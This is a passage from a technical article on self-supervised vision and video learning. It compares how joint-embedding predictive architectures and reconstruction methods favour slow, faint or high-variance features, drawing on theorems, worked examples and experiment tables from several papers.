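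The speaker's voice is slower still, and another comparison in the same experiments suggests that it can interfere with learning speech sounds. Accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3% when the negatives came only from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came only from other recordings by the same speaker. The voice helps to pick out the true continuation only in the first case. The seven-point difference is what one would expect if the voice had displaced some of the phonetic content, though van den Oord and colleagues did not report how well the speaker could be identified in each case.

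### A world in which agreement recovers everything

Klindt and colleagues formalized this intuition in 2026 in a set of theorems that they describe as the first of their kind for JEPAs. They assume that an unknown function $g$ maps $N$ hidden variables $z$, such as position, colour and lighting, to each observation, $x = g(z)$. The encoder $f$ receives only $x$. If the composed map $h = f \circ g$ is a simple function of $z$, training has recovered the hidden variables up to that function.

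They assume that the hidden variables are independent, that both members of a positive pair follow the same distribution, and that the second member equals a function of the first plus independent noise. For the main result they also assume that each variable follows a standard bell curve and changes according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh noise, drawn independently for each variable, also from a standard bell curve, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. Every hidden variable has the same $\rho$. Klindt and colleagues defend the bell curve as the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions for a given mean and variance. They add that the quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences.

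The learner is an idealised version of LeJEPA in which SIGReg has succeeded completely:

$$\min_h\ \mathcal{L}(h) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N)$$

It has exactly as many outputs as there are hidden variables, and the aim is again to maximise the correlation between views while keeping the variance of the outputs fixed.

To find the outputs with the highest correlation, the proof breaks them down into Hermite polynomials. The first three are $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z$. They are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ follows a standard bell curve, and the step from one view to the next only rescales them:

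$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{He}_d(z') \mid z] = \rho^d\, \mathrm{He}_d(z)$$

For $d = 2$, the expected value of $z'^2$ given $z$ is $\rho^2 z^2 + 1 - \rho^2$, and subtracting 1 leaves $\rho^2(z^2 - 1)$. With $\rho = 0.95$, the variable correlates at 0.95 between views, its quadratic version at about 0.90 and its cubic version at about 0.86.

Any output with zero mean and unit variance is a mixture of such pieces, including products of different variables. If $w_d$ is the share of its variance at degree $d$, then

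$$\mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)] = w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

The two sides are equal only when $w_1 = 1$, meaning the output is linear. Any nonlinearity moves variance to higher-degree terms, where the correlation is lower. For example, an output with 90% of its variance in the linear term and 10% in the quadratic term has a correlation of 0.945 instead of 0.95.

Theorem 1 follows from adding up the outputs:

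$$\mathcal{L}(h) \ge 2(1-\rho)N, \quad \text{with equality if and only if } h(z) = Qz \text{ for an orthogonal matrix } Q$$

The best encoder recovers all the hidden variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. It can't leave one out, because $N$ independent outputs that are linear in $N$ variables must depend on all of them. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up, stresses that each output may blend several hidden variables because of the rotation, and that the JEPA objective on its own does not separate them.

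Theorem 2 is a converse for the class of worlds defined by the three general assumptions. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, then the hidden variables must follow a bell curve. The slowest function of a single variable always preserves the order of its values, but it is linear only when the variable follows a bell curve. For other distributions, an encoder may recover a nonlinearly distorted version of the variable. This distortion matters for a linear probe, but as far as crowding out is concerned, it is less harmful than losing the variable.

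Theorem 3 covers encoders that are only nearly optimal. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the agreement loss over the best value for outputs of the same variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the covariance matrix of the outputs is from the identity. Then some orthogonal $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

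The denominator is $2(\rho - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of linear features and $\rho^2$ is the correlation of quadratic features. An excess loss of 0.01 gives $D \approx 0.11$ when $\rho = 0.95$ and $D \approx 0.51$ when $\rho = 0.99$. When everything is very slow, the two correlations are nearly equal, so the loss has to be much closer to its minimum before the bound guarantees much.

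### Experiments inside and outside the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues tested Theorem 1 by scrambling between 2 and 4,096 simulated variables with an invertible neural network, always with $\rho = 0.95$. The encoder had the matching inverse architecture, so a lack of capacity could not explain a failure. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear fit explains. A linear fit to the scrambled data itself scored 0.72 to 0.79. Encoders trained with either SIGReg or VICReg scored above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 variables, SIGReg scored 0.663 with batches of 256 examples and 0.999 with batches of 1,024. InfoNCE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 from 64 variables upward, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to a poorly scaled similarity function.

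Another experiment used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from the process the theorem assumes, recovery rose from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.9$ and above. In a separate test with eight variables, adding a predictor, which the theorem does not cover, made almost no difference. The scores were 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a nonlinear one.

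The hidden variables behind photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues probed for nine human-annotated properties, including object class, pose, colour and background. LeJEPA averaged 67.7% balanced accuracy, against 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO, two other self-supervised methods trained on the same images. An untrained network scored 54.5%, and chance is 50%. They compared all the encoders in 64 dimensions and acknowledge that this reduction removes proportionally more from the rival methods. The result fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't test whether a nuisance signal displaces other features from the representation.

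### Variables that change at different speeds

The worry about clouds and cyclists arises because clouds change much more slowly. Theorem 1 does not address this worry, because it gives every variable the same $\rho$ and so excludes slow nuisances. Klindt and colleagues do not dispute the mechanism behind the worry. They describe the optimal representation as one that extracts the slowest features, citing the 2022 dot experiments.

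This example uses their formula but is not from their paper. Suppose there are two hidden variables, a nuisance $n$ with $\rho = 0.99$ and a useful signal $s$ with $\rho = 0.70$. The encoder has two outputs, which only need to be uncorrelated and have unit variance. If it outputs $n$ and $s$, the correlations add up to $0.99 + 0.70 = 1.69$. If it ignores $s$ and outputs $n$ and a rescaled $n^2 - 1$, it gets a better score, $0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97$.

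A representation can have many outputs and still miss the signal. The correlation $0.99^d$ is 0.703 at $d = 35$ and drops below 0.70, to 0.696, at $d = 36$. So 35 functions of a single nuisance outrank the signal, which is captured only with the 36th output. With two independent nuisances, products such as $n_1 n_2$ also count, which gives 665 functions up to degree 35, more than enough to fill a representation of 192 numbers. With three nuisances there are 8,435. A fully static nuisance has $\rho = 1$, which the theorem excludes, and every function of it agrees perfectly between views.

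A real network won't easily compute a polynomial of degree 35, so these counts are upper limits on the size of the problem. They still show why spare dimensions are no guarantee, since functions of the stationary dot's position could have filled them in the three-dot test of *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*.

The appendix to Klindt and colleagues' paper gives the exact condition for uncorrelated outputs. The fastest hidden variable must be less than twice as fast as the slowest, where speed is the rate at which a variable's correlation decays. Equivalently, the lowest correlation must exceed the square of the highest. If a nuisance variable has a correlation of 0.99, the signal needs one above 0.98. Klindt and colleagues call equal speeds a necessary condition, but their inequality allows speeds to differ.

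Requiring the outputs to be fully Gaussian is stricter, and it rules out the simplest form of the problem. Although $n$ and $n^2 - 1$ are uncorrelated, the first determines the second, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola instead of a round cloud. VICReg's variance and covariance terms don't penalise this dependence, but SIGReg does. If the outputs had to follow a two-dimensional Gaussian exactly, no smooth function of $n$ alone would qualify, and a smooth encoder would have to use $s$ as well.

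Functions that are not smooth can get around this. Suppose the nuisance is a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Its odd-place digits and even-place digits form two independent numbers. Transforming each to a Gaussian gives two outputs that pass any test of Gaussianity, even though both come from one nuisance. If the nuisance is static, each output also stays the same over time. As with the similar construction in *H-JEPA*, training is unlikely to find such a function.

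In practice, SIGReg is a weighted penalty, so an encoder can depart somewhat from the bell curve if that improves agreement. Klindt and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave encoders more outputs than there were hidden variables. In one setting, the surplus outputs shrank toward zero. In the other, where two variables passed through a spiral-shaped distortion, the surplus outputs encoded nonlinear functions of those variables despite SIGReg. The researchers also report that when they gave the variables different values of $\rho$, the encoder recovered a quadratic function of the slow variable instead of the fast variable. They don't give figures for this check or name the regulariser.

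Their most informative test for this question used the simulated arm again, now with recorded movements from a trained controller. The encoder had two outputs, and they trained it with SIGReg. The shoulder changed more slowly than the wrist. In the table, the squared correlation is simple arithmetic on their rounded figures, and the other columns come from their results:

| Frames between views | Shoulder correlation | Shoulder correlation squared | Wrist correlation | Shoulder recovery ($R^2$) | Wrist recovery ($R^2$) |
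|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With views one or two frames apart, the encoder kept the slow shoulder and lost the wrist completely. The condition on squared correlations predicts this, because 0.998 is greater than 0.996. At 16 frames the inequality reverses, though by no more than the rounding, and wrist recovery peaks at 0.87. The match is imperfect, because at 8 frames the condition still fails narrowly but the encoder recovered the wrist well.

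The data also break other assumptions. Neither joint angle follows a bell curve. At wide spacings, the encoder recovered the faster joint better than the slower one, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to the shoulder turning past half a circle. Unequal speed therefore probably helps explain why the wrist angle was lost, but this experiment can't isolate its effect.

Widening the gap between views helped here, as it did with speech. The theorem assumes a simple process in which a wider gap wouldn't help, because it raises every correlation to the same power and leaves the ratio of speeds unchanged. The arm's movements don't follow that process.

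An older method, the extension of Slow Feature Analysis that Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott published in 2014, handles variables with unequal speeds. As Klindt and colleagues describe it, the method extracts the slowest variable, removes every nonlinear function of it from the data, and then looks for the next. In the example above, this would remove all 35 functions of the nuisance at once. The method works only if the variables have different speeds, but it recovers them one by one instead of as a rotated mixture. Errors build up with each round, and Klindt and colleagues consider it practical for no more than about six variables.

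### Nuisances and the room for them

Even where Theorem 1 holds, the hidden variables that the optimal encoder recovers include the nuisance variables. If the clouds are one of the $N$ variables, it represents them as faithfully as it represents the cyclist.

If the representation has room for every variable, including the clouds does little damage. A linear classifier can give them zero weight. Klindt and colleagues also prove that if an encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation, a planner that measures distances in the representation chooses the same actions as one that works with the true variables. If the driver's actions don't affect the clouds, the clouds add the same expected distance to every plan, so they don't change which plan is best. Because of the rotation, however, deleting a single output won't remove the clouds. *DSReg* aims to recover the individual variables instead.

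The situation changes when the encoder has fewer outputs than the world has variables. Klindt and colleagues tested this with eight hidden variables of equal speed. Two outputs recovered 24% of the variance, four recovered 49%, six recovered 74% and eight recovered 99%. The encoder kept as many independent combinations of the variables as it had outputs and dropped the rest. When all speeds are equal, every choice of combinations gives the same agreement, so agreement doesn't determine which ones the encoder keeps.

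When hidden variables change at different speeds, an encoder that copies some of them unchanged gets the best agreement by copying the slowest. If those variables are independent and Gaussian, the encoder also satisfies SIGReg exactly, no matter how many faster variables it omits. A driving model with too few dimensions to represent all the scenery, weather and lighting could then reach the lowest loss available to such encoders without representing a cyclist.

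## Low-variance features under latent prediction and under reconstruction

A joint-embedding method may fail to represent a distant cyclist because the sky changes more slowly. A reconstruction method may also miss the cyclist, but because the cyclist's thirty pixels contribute little to its error, regardless of how quickly they change. For the same reason, a reconstruction method is less likely to encode faint nuisances, such as a camera's processing trace, so which method is safer depends on how strongly the nuisance alters the image.

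### Why pixel error favours large features

The simplest reconstruction method is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an image into $K$ numbers, expands them again, and minimises the squared error over the pixels. Its best solution is principal component analysis. If the data have variances $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ along their principal directions, the error that remains is

$$\sum_{i>K} v_i$$

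Keeping a direction therefore reduces the reconstruction error by exactly the variance along that direction. If the scenery has variance 100 and a distant brake light has variance 1, keeping the scenery reduces the error a hundred times as much as keeping the brake light.

A deep autoencoder with enough capacity for both high- and low-variance features still learns the high-variance ones first. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) prove that for a high-capacity encoder the linear analysis holds at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. They also tracked several deep autoencoders during training and found that they learned the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. This may explain why the representations of masked autoencoders keep improving after 1,600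 passes through ImageNet, long after the reconstructions look convincing.

The delay matters if the features learned late are the useful ones. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained and tested a small convolutional classifier on images from TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with the training and test images filtered in the same way. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy when the images kept only the high-variance directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the low-variance directions, which explain 20%.

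The two sets of directions overlap, since their shares add up to 110%. They also differ greatly in number, because most of the variance in natural images lies in a few directions. The low-variance directions together therefore hold a lot of information about what a picture shows, but a single one may hold very little.

The result also depends on the images. For pictures without a background, the directions that help reconstruction are largely the ones that help classification, even when the representation has only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. The match gets worse with backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution. On TinyImagenet, the match improves only in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a complete match would need a representation with as many dimensions as the image.

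Pixel error is also a poor guide to whether a network has learned these useful features, since they barely affect it. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to almost 90%.

Hiding parts of the image during training helps, and they cite a rise in a masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. But in their linear analysis, they prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input leaves performance on every labelled task unchanged. The best mask size varies between datasets, and most forms of masking made the match worse on a set of handwritten Arabic digits.

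### The order of learning in a deep linear network

Latent prediction has no pixel error, so the size of a feature could matter less. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (2024), worked out the order of learning for both methods in a model simple enough to solve. The encoder is a product of $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, $\bar W = W^L \cdots W^1$, and a single further matrix $V$ serves as predictor or decoder. For two views $x$ and $y$ of the same thing, the losses are

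$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V\bar W x - \mathrm{SG}(\bar W)\,y\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V\bar W x - y\rVert^2$$

MAE stands for masked autoencoder. SG, or stop-gradient, means that each training step treats the target encoder's weights as constants. Stop-gradient is a common way to prevent collapse. The model has no variance term or other regulariser.

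Each feature $i$ is one coordinate of the input and has two parameters. Its covariance $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly its values in the two views vary together. Its regression coefficient divides that by its variance $\sigma_i^2$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the feature has the same variance in both views, $\rho_i$ is the correlation between its values in the two views, which Klindt and colleagues also call $\rho$. Noise that differs between the views raises the variance but not the covariance, so it lowers $\rho_i$.

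Littwin and colleagues assume that features are uncorrelated with one another and that all weights start out small and balanced across layers. The encoder's weight on a feature, $w$, then follows an equation of its own:

$$\text{JEPA: } \dot w = \lambda\, w^{3-1/L} - \sigma^2 w^3, \qquad \text{MAE: } \dot w = \lambda\, w^{2-1/L} - \sigma^2 w^3$$

The first term makes the weight grow and the second holds it back. The growth term in the JEPA equation has an extra factor of $w$ because the target has also passed through the encoder, so a feature that the encoder barely registers gives only a faint target. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which gives the final weights

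$$w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{MAE}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

With more layers, a JEPA suppresses noisy features more and more strongly. Reconstruction never reduces the weight below $\rho$.

If the weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, the time to learn a feature is approximately

$$t_{\text{JEPA}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{n=1}^{2L-1}\frac{L}{n\,\rho^{\,2L-n-1}\,\varepsilon^{n/L}}, \qquad t_{\text{MAE}} \approx \frac{L}{\lambda\,(L-1)\,\varepsilon^{(L-1)/L}}$$

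where the second formula requires at least two layers. Both times are inversely proportional to the covariance. Only the JEPA formula contains $\rho$, and its largest term, $n = 2L-1$, does not.

Consider two features with equal covariance. The first has variance 1 and is identical in both views, so its covariance is 1 and $\rho = 1$. The second consists of a shared signal with variance 1 and fresh noise with variance 1 in each view. Its covariance is also 1, but its variance is 2, so $\rho = 0.5$. The clean feature ends with a weight of 1 under both methods. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formulas give these values for the noisy one:

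| Encoder layers | Final weight, JEPA | Final weight, reconstruction | Extra learning time compared with the clean feature, JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 28% |

Reconstruction learns the two features at nearly the same time at all three depths. In a JEPA, the delay between them is modest even with five layers, and the features differ mainly in their final weights.

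Littwin and colleagues also trained such networks from ordinary random starting weights on simulated data. When features with higher covariance also had higher regression coefficients, the JEPA and reconstruction learned them in the same order. When features with higher covariance had lower regression coefficients, reconstruction still learned the features with the highest covariance first, while the JEPA completely reversed the order. The small delays in the table don't rule out this reversal, because the regression coefficient has more influence when the starting weights are larger or the encoder is deeper, and it can decide the order when covariances are close.

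Littwin and colleagues suggest that a preference for predictable, low-variance features may help JEPAs learn semantic content quickly, citing Balestriero and LeCun's finding that this content lies in low-variance directions. But the two papers use "low-variance" differently. In Littwin and colleagues' paper, a feature with lower variance at the same covariance has less noise, whereas Balestriero and LeCun mean that a feature accounts for little of the variation in the pixels. A feature with low variance in this second sense also has a small covariance, because the covariance can't exceed the variance. Littwin and colleagues' formulas then predict that it will be learned slowly under both latent prediction and reconstruction.

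### A faint pattern that both views share

The two effects oppose each other for a faint pattern that is identical in both views, such as a processing trace that runs through a whole video. Its covariance is tiny but equals its variance, so its regression coefficient is 1, the highest possible value. Littwin and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to "spurious or slow features", but they don't work out this case. The following calculation applies their formulas to it.

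If the pattern has a variance of 0.01 and the useful feature is the noisy one from the example, with covariance 1 and $\rho = 0.5$, the pattern's small covariance multiplies its learning time by 100. Its perfect predictability offsets only a little of that, so in a five-layer encoder the pattern takes about 78 times as long to appear as the useful feature. It would appear first only if its covariance were at least 78% of the useful feature's. So if the starting weights are small and training stops early, the encoder learns very little of the pattern.

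If training continues for long enough, the regression coefficient can win. With five layers, the weight on the pattern eventually reaches 1 and the weight on the useful feature stops at 0.03. How much each contributes to the representation also depends on its size in the input. Multiplying the squared final weight by the variance gives a contribution of

$$w^2\sigma^2 = \rho^{2L}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\rho} = \lambda\,\rho^{2L-1}$$

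This is 0.01 for the pattern and about 0.002 for the useful feature, so the pattern ends up contributing five times as much. The general condition for this reversal is

$$\lambda_{\text{pattern}} > \lambda_{\text{useful}}\;\rho_{\text{useful}}^{\,2L-1}$$

Here it holds for encoders with four or more layers. With five layers, reconstruction leaves the useful feature's contribution at 0.63, still 63 times the pattern's. In a JEPA with fourteen or more layers, the useful feature's final weight would be below the starting value of 0.0001, so its weight would shrink from the beginning.

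The reversal therefore requires a noisy competitor, a deep encoder and long training. A useful feature that the first view predicts perfectly also has $\rho = 1$, and the pattern does not overtake it at any depth. The model also cannot amplify a faint feature, because no weight can grow beyond 1.

An experiment with trained networks found a stronger effect than this model suggests. As Levy and colleagues describe it, the Enigma Team's *The obsessed encoder* (2026) reports that even a small pattern added to the observations took up most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but that the encoder ignored the same kind of pattern when it changed with every observation. This comparison isolates persistence as the cause, since the encoder should have represented a merely conspicuous pattern in both conditions. Levy and colleagues' description doesn't give the pattern's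 strength, the encoder's depth or the method of preventing collapse, which the formulas need to predict the outcome.

### Methods that standardise their outputs

A pattern can dominate the representation more easily when the loss requires every output to have the same variance, as VICReg and SIGReg do approximately. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved this case exactly for linear networks in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Their joint-embedding method makes the outputs for two augmented views of an input agree, while requiring the $k$ outputs to be uncorrelated and each have an average square of 1. Their reconstruction method encodes an augmented version of the input as $k$ numbers and reconstructs the original input from them.

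Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and the augmentations keep them so. Let $c$ be the variance of a feature across the original inputs, which both views share, and let $a$ be the extra variance that the augmentations add. The general solutions then reduce to a score for each feature, and each method keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores:

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{c}{c+a}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{c}{\sqrt{c+a}}$$

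The joint-embedding score is a proportion. Making a feature ten times fainter leaves it unchanged as long as the augmentation's effect on the feature shrinks with it. The reconstruction score falls to a tenth. The values in this example are invented to show how far the two rankings can differ:

| Feature | Shared variance $c$ | Added variance $a$ | Joint-embedding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
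| Faint pattern | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Useful feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Strong nuisance | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

With room for one feature, joint embedding keeps the faint pattern and reconstruction keeps the strong nuisance. Neither keeps the useful one.

This gives a simple explanation of the Enigma Team's result. A random pattern over a hundred pixels consists of a hundred independent features. If the pattern stays fixed within a sequence, and consecutive observations serve as the two views, each of these features scores 1, however faint it is. The encoder would fill a hundred outputs with them before including any feature that changes between views. A linear function of the pattern is enough to do this. If the pattern changes with every observation, the views share none of its variance, so its features score 0. The explanation applies only if the Enigma Team's training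 method constrained the variance of the outputs in this way.

### How closely augmentations must match the nuisance

Van Assel and colleagues use these solutions to determine when each method discards irrelevant features. In their model, $k$ components of the input are useful and the rest contain only noise. The augmentations can include the same kind of noise as the irrelevant components, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the two views differ more in the irrelevant components, which favors discarding them.

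Supervised learning doesn't need this help if it has enough data, because it sees many inputs with the same label and different noise. Van Assel and colleagues prove that the two self-supervised methods do need it: even with unlimited data, they recover the useful components only if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold. For a single irrelevant component with variance $c$ that no other augmentation affects, the thresholds are

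$$\text{joint embedding: } \alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{c}{\eta^2} - 1$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the lowest scores of any useful component under joint embedding and reconstruction.

For the useful feature in the table, $\delta$ and $\eta^2$ are both 0.67. Joint embedding therefore needs $\alpha^2$ above 0.5, which means the augmentations have to vary the nuisance by more than half its natural variance, whether it is faint or strong. Reconstruction needs no matching augmentation for the faint nuisance, but it needs $\alpha^2$ above 5 for the strong one. Joint embedding and reconstruction have the same requirement when the nuisance has a variance of 1.

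Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which augmentations would remove them, and joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong or suitable augmentations are available. They consider irrelevant features usually strong in real data, citing image backgrounds and differences between batches of gene activity measurements.

If the nuisance doesn't vary between the views, $\alpha$ is zero and joint embedding keeps the nuisance, however strong it is. This fits the moving-dot experiments, where reconstruction found the dot against fixed backgrounds and both JEPAs failed to.

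Ordinary augmentations may remove a faint pattern even if nobody designed them to. Adding unrelated pixel noise with a variance of 0.01 would lower the score of the faint pattern in the table from 1 to 0.5, below that of the useful feature. The same noise would barely affect a nuisance with a variance of 4. But it would also lower the score of a faint feature that matters, such as the distant cyclist, because the formula does not account for which features are useful.

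### Evidence from trained networks

Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on linear networks first, using handwritten digits with added noise. The results followed the predictions for weak and strong noise. They then compared deep networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, after corrupting the images at several levels of severity. BYOL and DINO are joint-embedding methods. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on each representation, at the lowest and highest severity:

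| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7% to 58.7% | 67.2% to 56.4% | 70.1% to 63.8% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7% to 60.2% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 69.4% to 64.9% | 10.5% |
| MAE | 64.9% to 46.8% | 61.6% to 44.8% | 64.1% to 51.3% | 25.1% |

Reconstruction lost about twice as much accuracy as latent prediction, as the theory predicts for strong irrelevant variation. The theory also predicts that faint irrelevant patterns favour reconstruction, but the experiment doesn't test this because none of its corruptions is faint. Pixelation and blur also remove detail, so they don't exactly match a theory about added noise. BYOL used a different network architecture from DINO and MAE, but the gap was just as clear between DINO and MAE, which shared one.

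In another experiment, Van Assel and colleagues trained VICReg on small photographs covered in heavy fog. The classes became much harder to tell apart in its representation, while a supervised network was less affected. Adding mild fog as an augmentation separated the classes again, although the evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot of the representations.

Pixel error itself may not be the cause of reconstruction's weakness. In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) compared a JEPA with an autoencoder on a simulated linear system with a known state and adjustable noise. The JEPA at first seemed far more robust. In further tests, they traced much of the autoencoder's failure to differences between the two training objectives and to which components fit through its bottleneck. Principal component analysis showed the same bottleneck effect. They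 therefore propose autoencoders with gates that learn to select what is predictable. They agree with Balestriero and LeCun that limited capacity is part of the problem, but their account suggests that a reconstruction method could better select what to encode.

A system can also use both methods, which these comparisons treat as alternatives. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a video encoder, the teacher, to predict pixels and then freeze it. A second encoder, the student, learns to predict the teacher's representations. Li and colleagues report that the students outperform the encoders of V-JEPA 2, a large video JEPA from Meta, on a range of tests with frozen representations, and that small and mediocre teachers still produce good students.

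Training a JEPA to predict the output of a frozen, pixel-trained teacher removes one way it can come to favour a nuisance feature. An ordinary JEPA can fill its own target with a fixed pattern, but a frozen teacher's output doesn't change as the student trains. If the teacher left out a faint pattern, encoding it doesn't help the student predict the teacher's output. The same is true of useful details the teacher left out, such as a distant cyclist.

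## The case that pairs and links between features decide what is kept

Training against a frozen teacher changes which features a student network learns, even though the clouds in the video change as slowly as before and the brake lights are just as small. This fits the view that joint-embedding training does not inherently favour any kind of feature. On this view, whether the encoder keeps a feature depends on whether both members of a positive pair contain it and whether it helps predict other features that the encoder keeps.

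In dash-cam training, for example, developers could pair frames of the same junction from different days instead of frames taken moments apart on one drive. Each pair would then share a road layout but have different clouds, so encoding the clouds would raise the error no matter how slowly they drift.

### Controlling what two views share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tested this with videos of a handwritten digit that moves at constant speed over a fixed photograph and bounces off the edges. One member of each pair, or view, was a run of past frames, and the other was a single image. They composed that image so that it matched a later frame in some respects and was random in the others. After contrastive training they froze the encoder and fitted linear models for the class of the digit, the class of the background and the digit's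 position:

| What the views share | Error, digit class | Error, background class | Error, position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
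| Supervised training | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

The digits and backgrounds each have ten classes, so guessing gives an error of 90%. The encoder learned the background only when the second view shared it, even though the background never changes within a video. Slowness alone was therefore not enough to make the encoder learn the background.

Sharing a feature between views was not enough to keep it either. Whenever the views shared both the background and the digit, the model learned the background at the expense of the digit. Neither changes during a video, so slowness can't explain this result. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more information and so serves as a shortcut. The model also learned the digit at the expense of its position, which does fit a preference for slow features, because the position changes.

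Their recommendation uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. The best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of an input $x$ share as little as possible while each keeps everything that bears on the label $y$:

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

The rule depends on $y$, so no choice of views suits every task. Tian and colleagues paired small patches at different distances from each other in real photographs. Classification accuracy peaked at an offset of 128 pixels and was lower at smaller and larger offsets.

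Later work is more cautious about the premise that views share everything useful. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adopts it as an idealised principle and notes that whether it holds depends on the views and the downstream task. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) objects that it ignores predictive information found in only one view, such as a brake light that is cropped out of the other.

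A feature can also be present in both views and still be too faint to learn. According to *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), self-supervised models keep features that vary more across images than they do under augmentation. They tend to miss valuable features that change an image only slightly, because these are hard to distinguish from augmentation noise. This agrees with the linear theory of Van Assel and colleagues, in which a feature's score falls as augmentations add variance to it.

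### How few bits a contrastive loss needs

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured how much learning one shared feature interferes with learning another. They used SimCLR, the contrastive image method from the moving-dot experiments. In one dataset, they stamped a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine places. As they increased the number of distinct digits in the training set, the encoder got better at recognizing digits and much worse at recognizing objects. Object recognition hardly declined in a supervised network trained on the same images.

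Another dataset placed two digits on one canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other grew from 20 to 80 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
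| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

The small digit never changed, so the competing digit must have caused the loss. The number of objects was not the problem, because SimCLR did as well with eight equal-sized digits on the canvas as with one.

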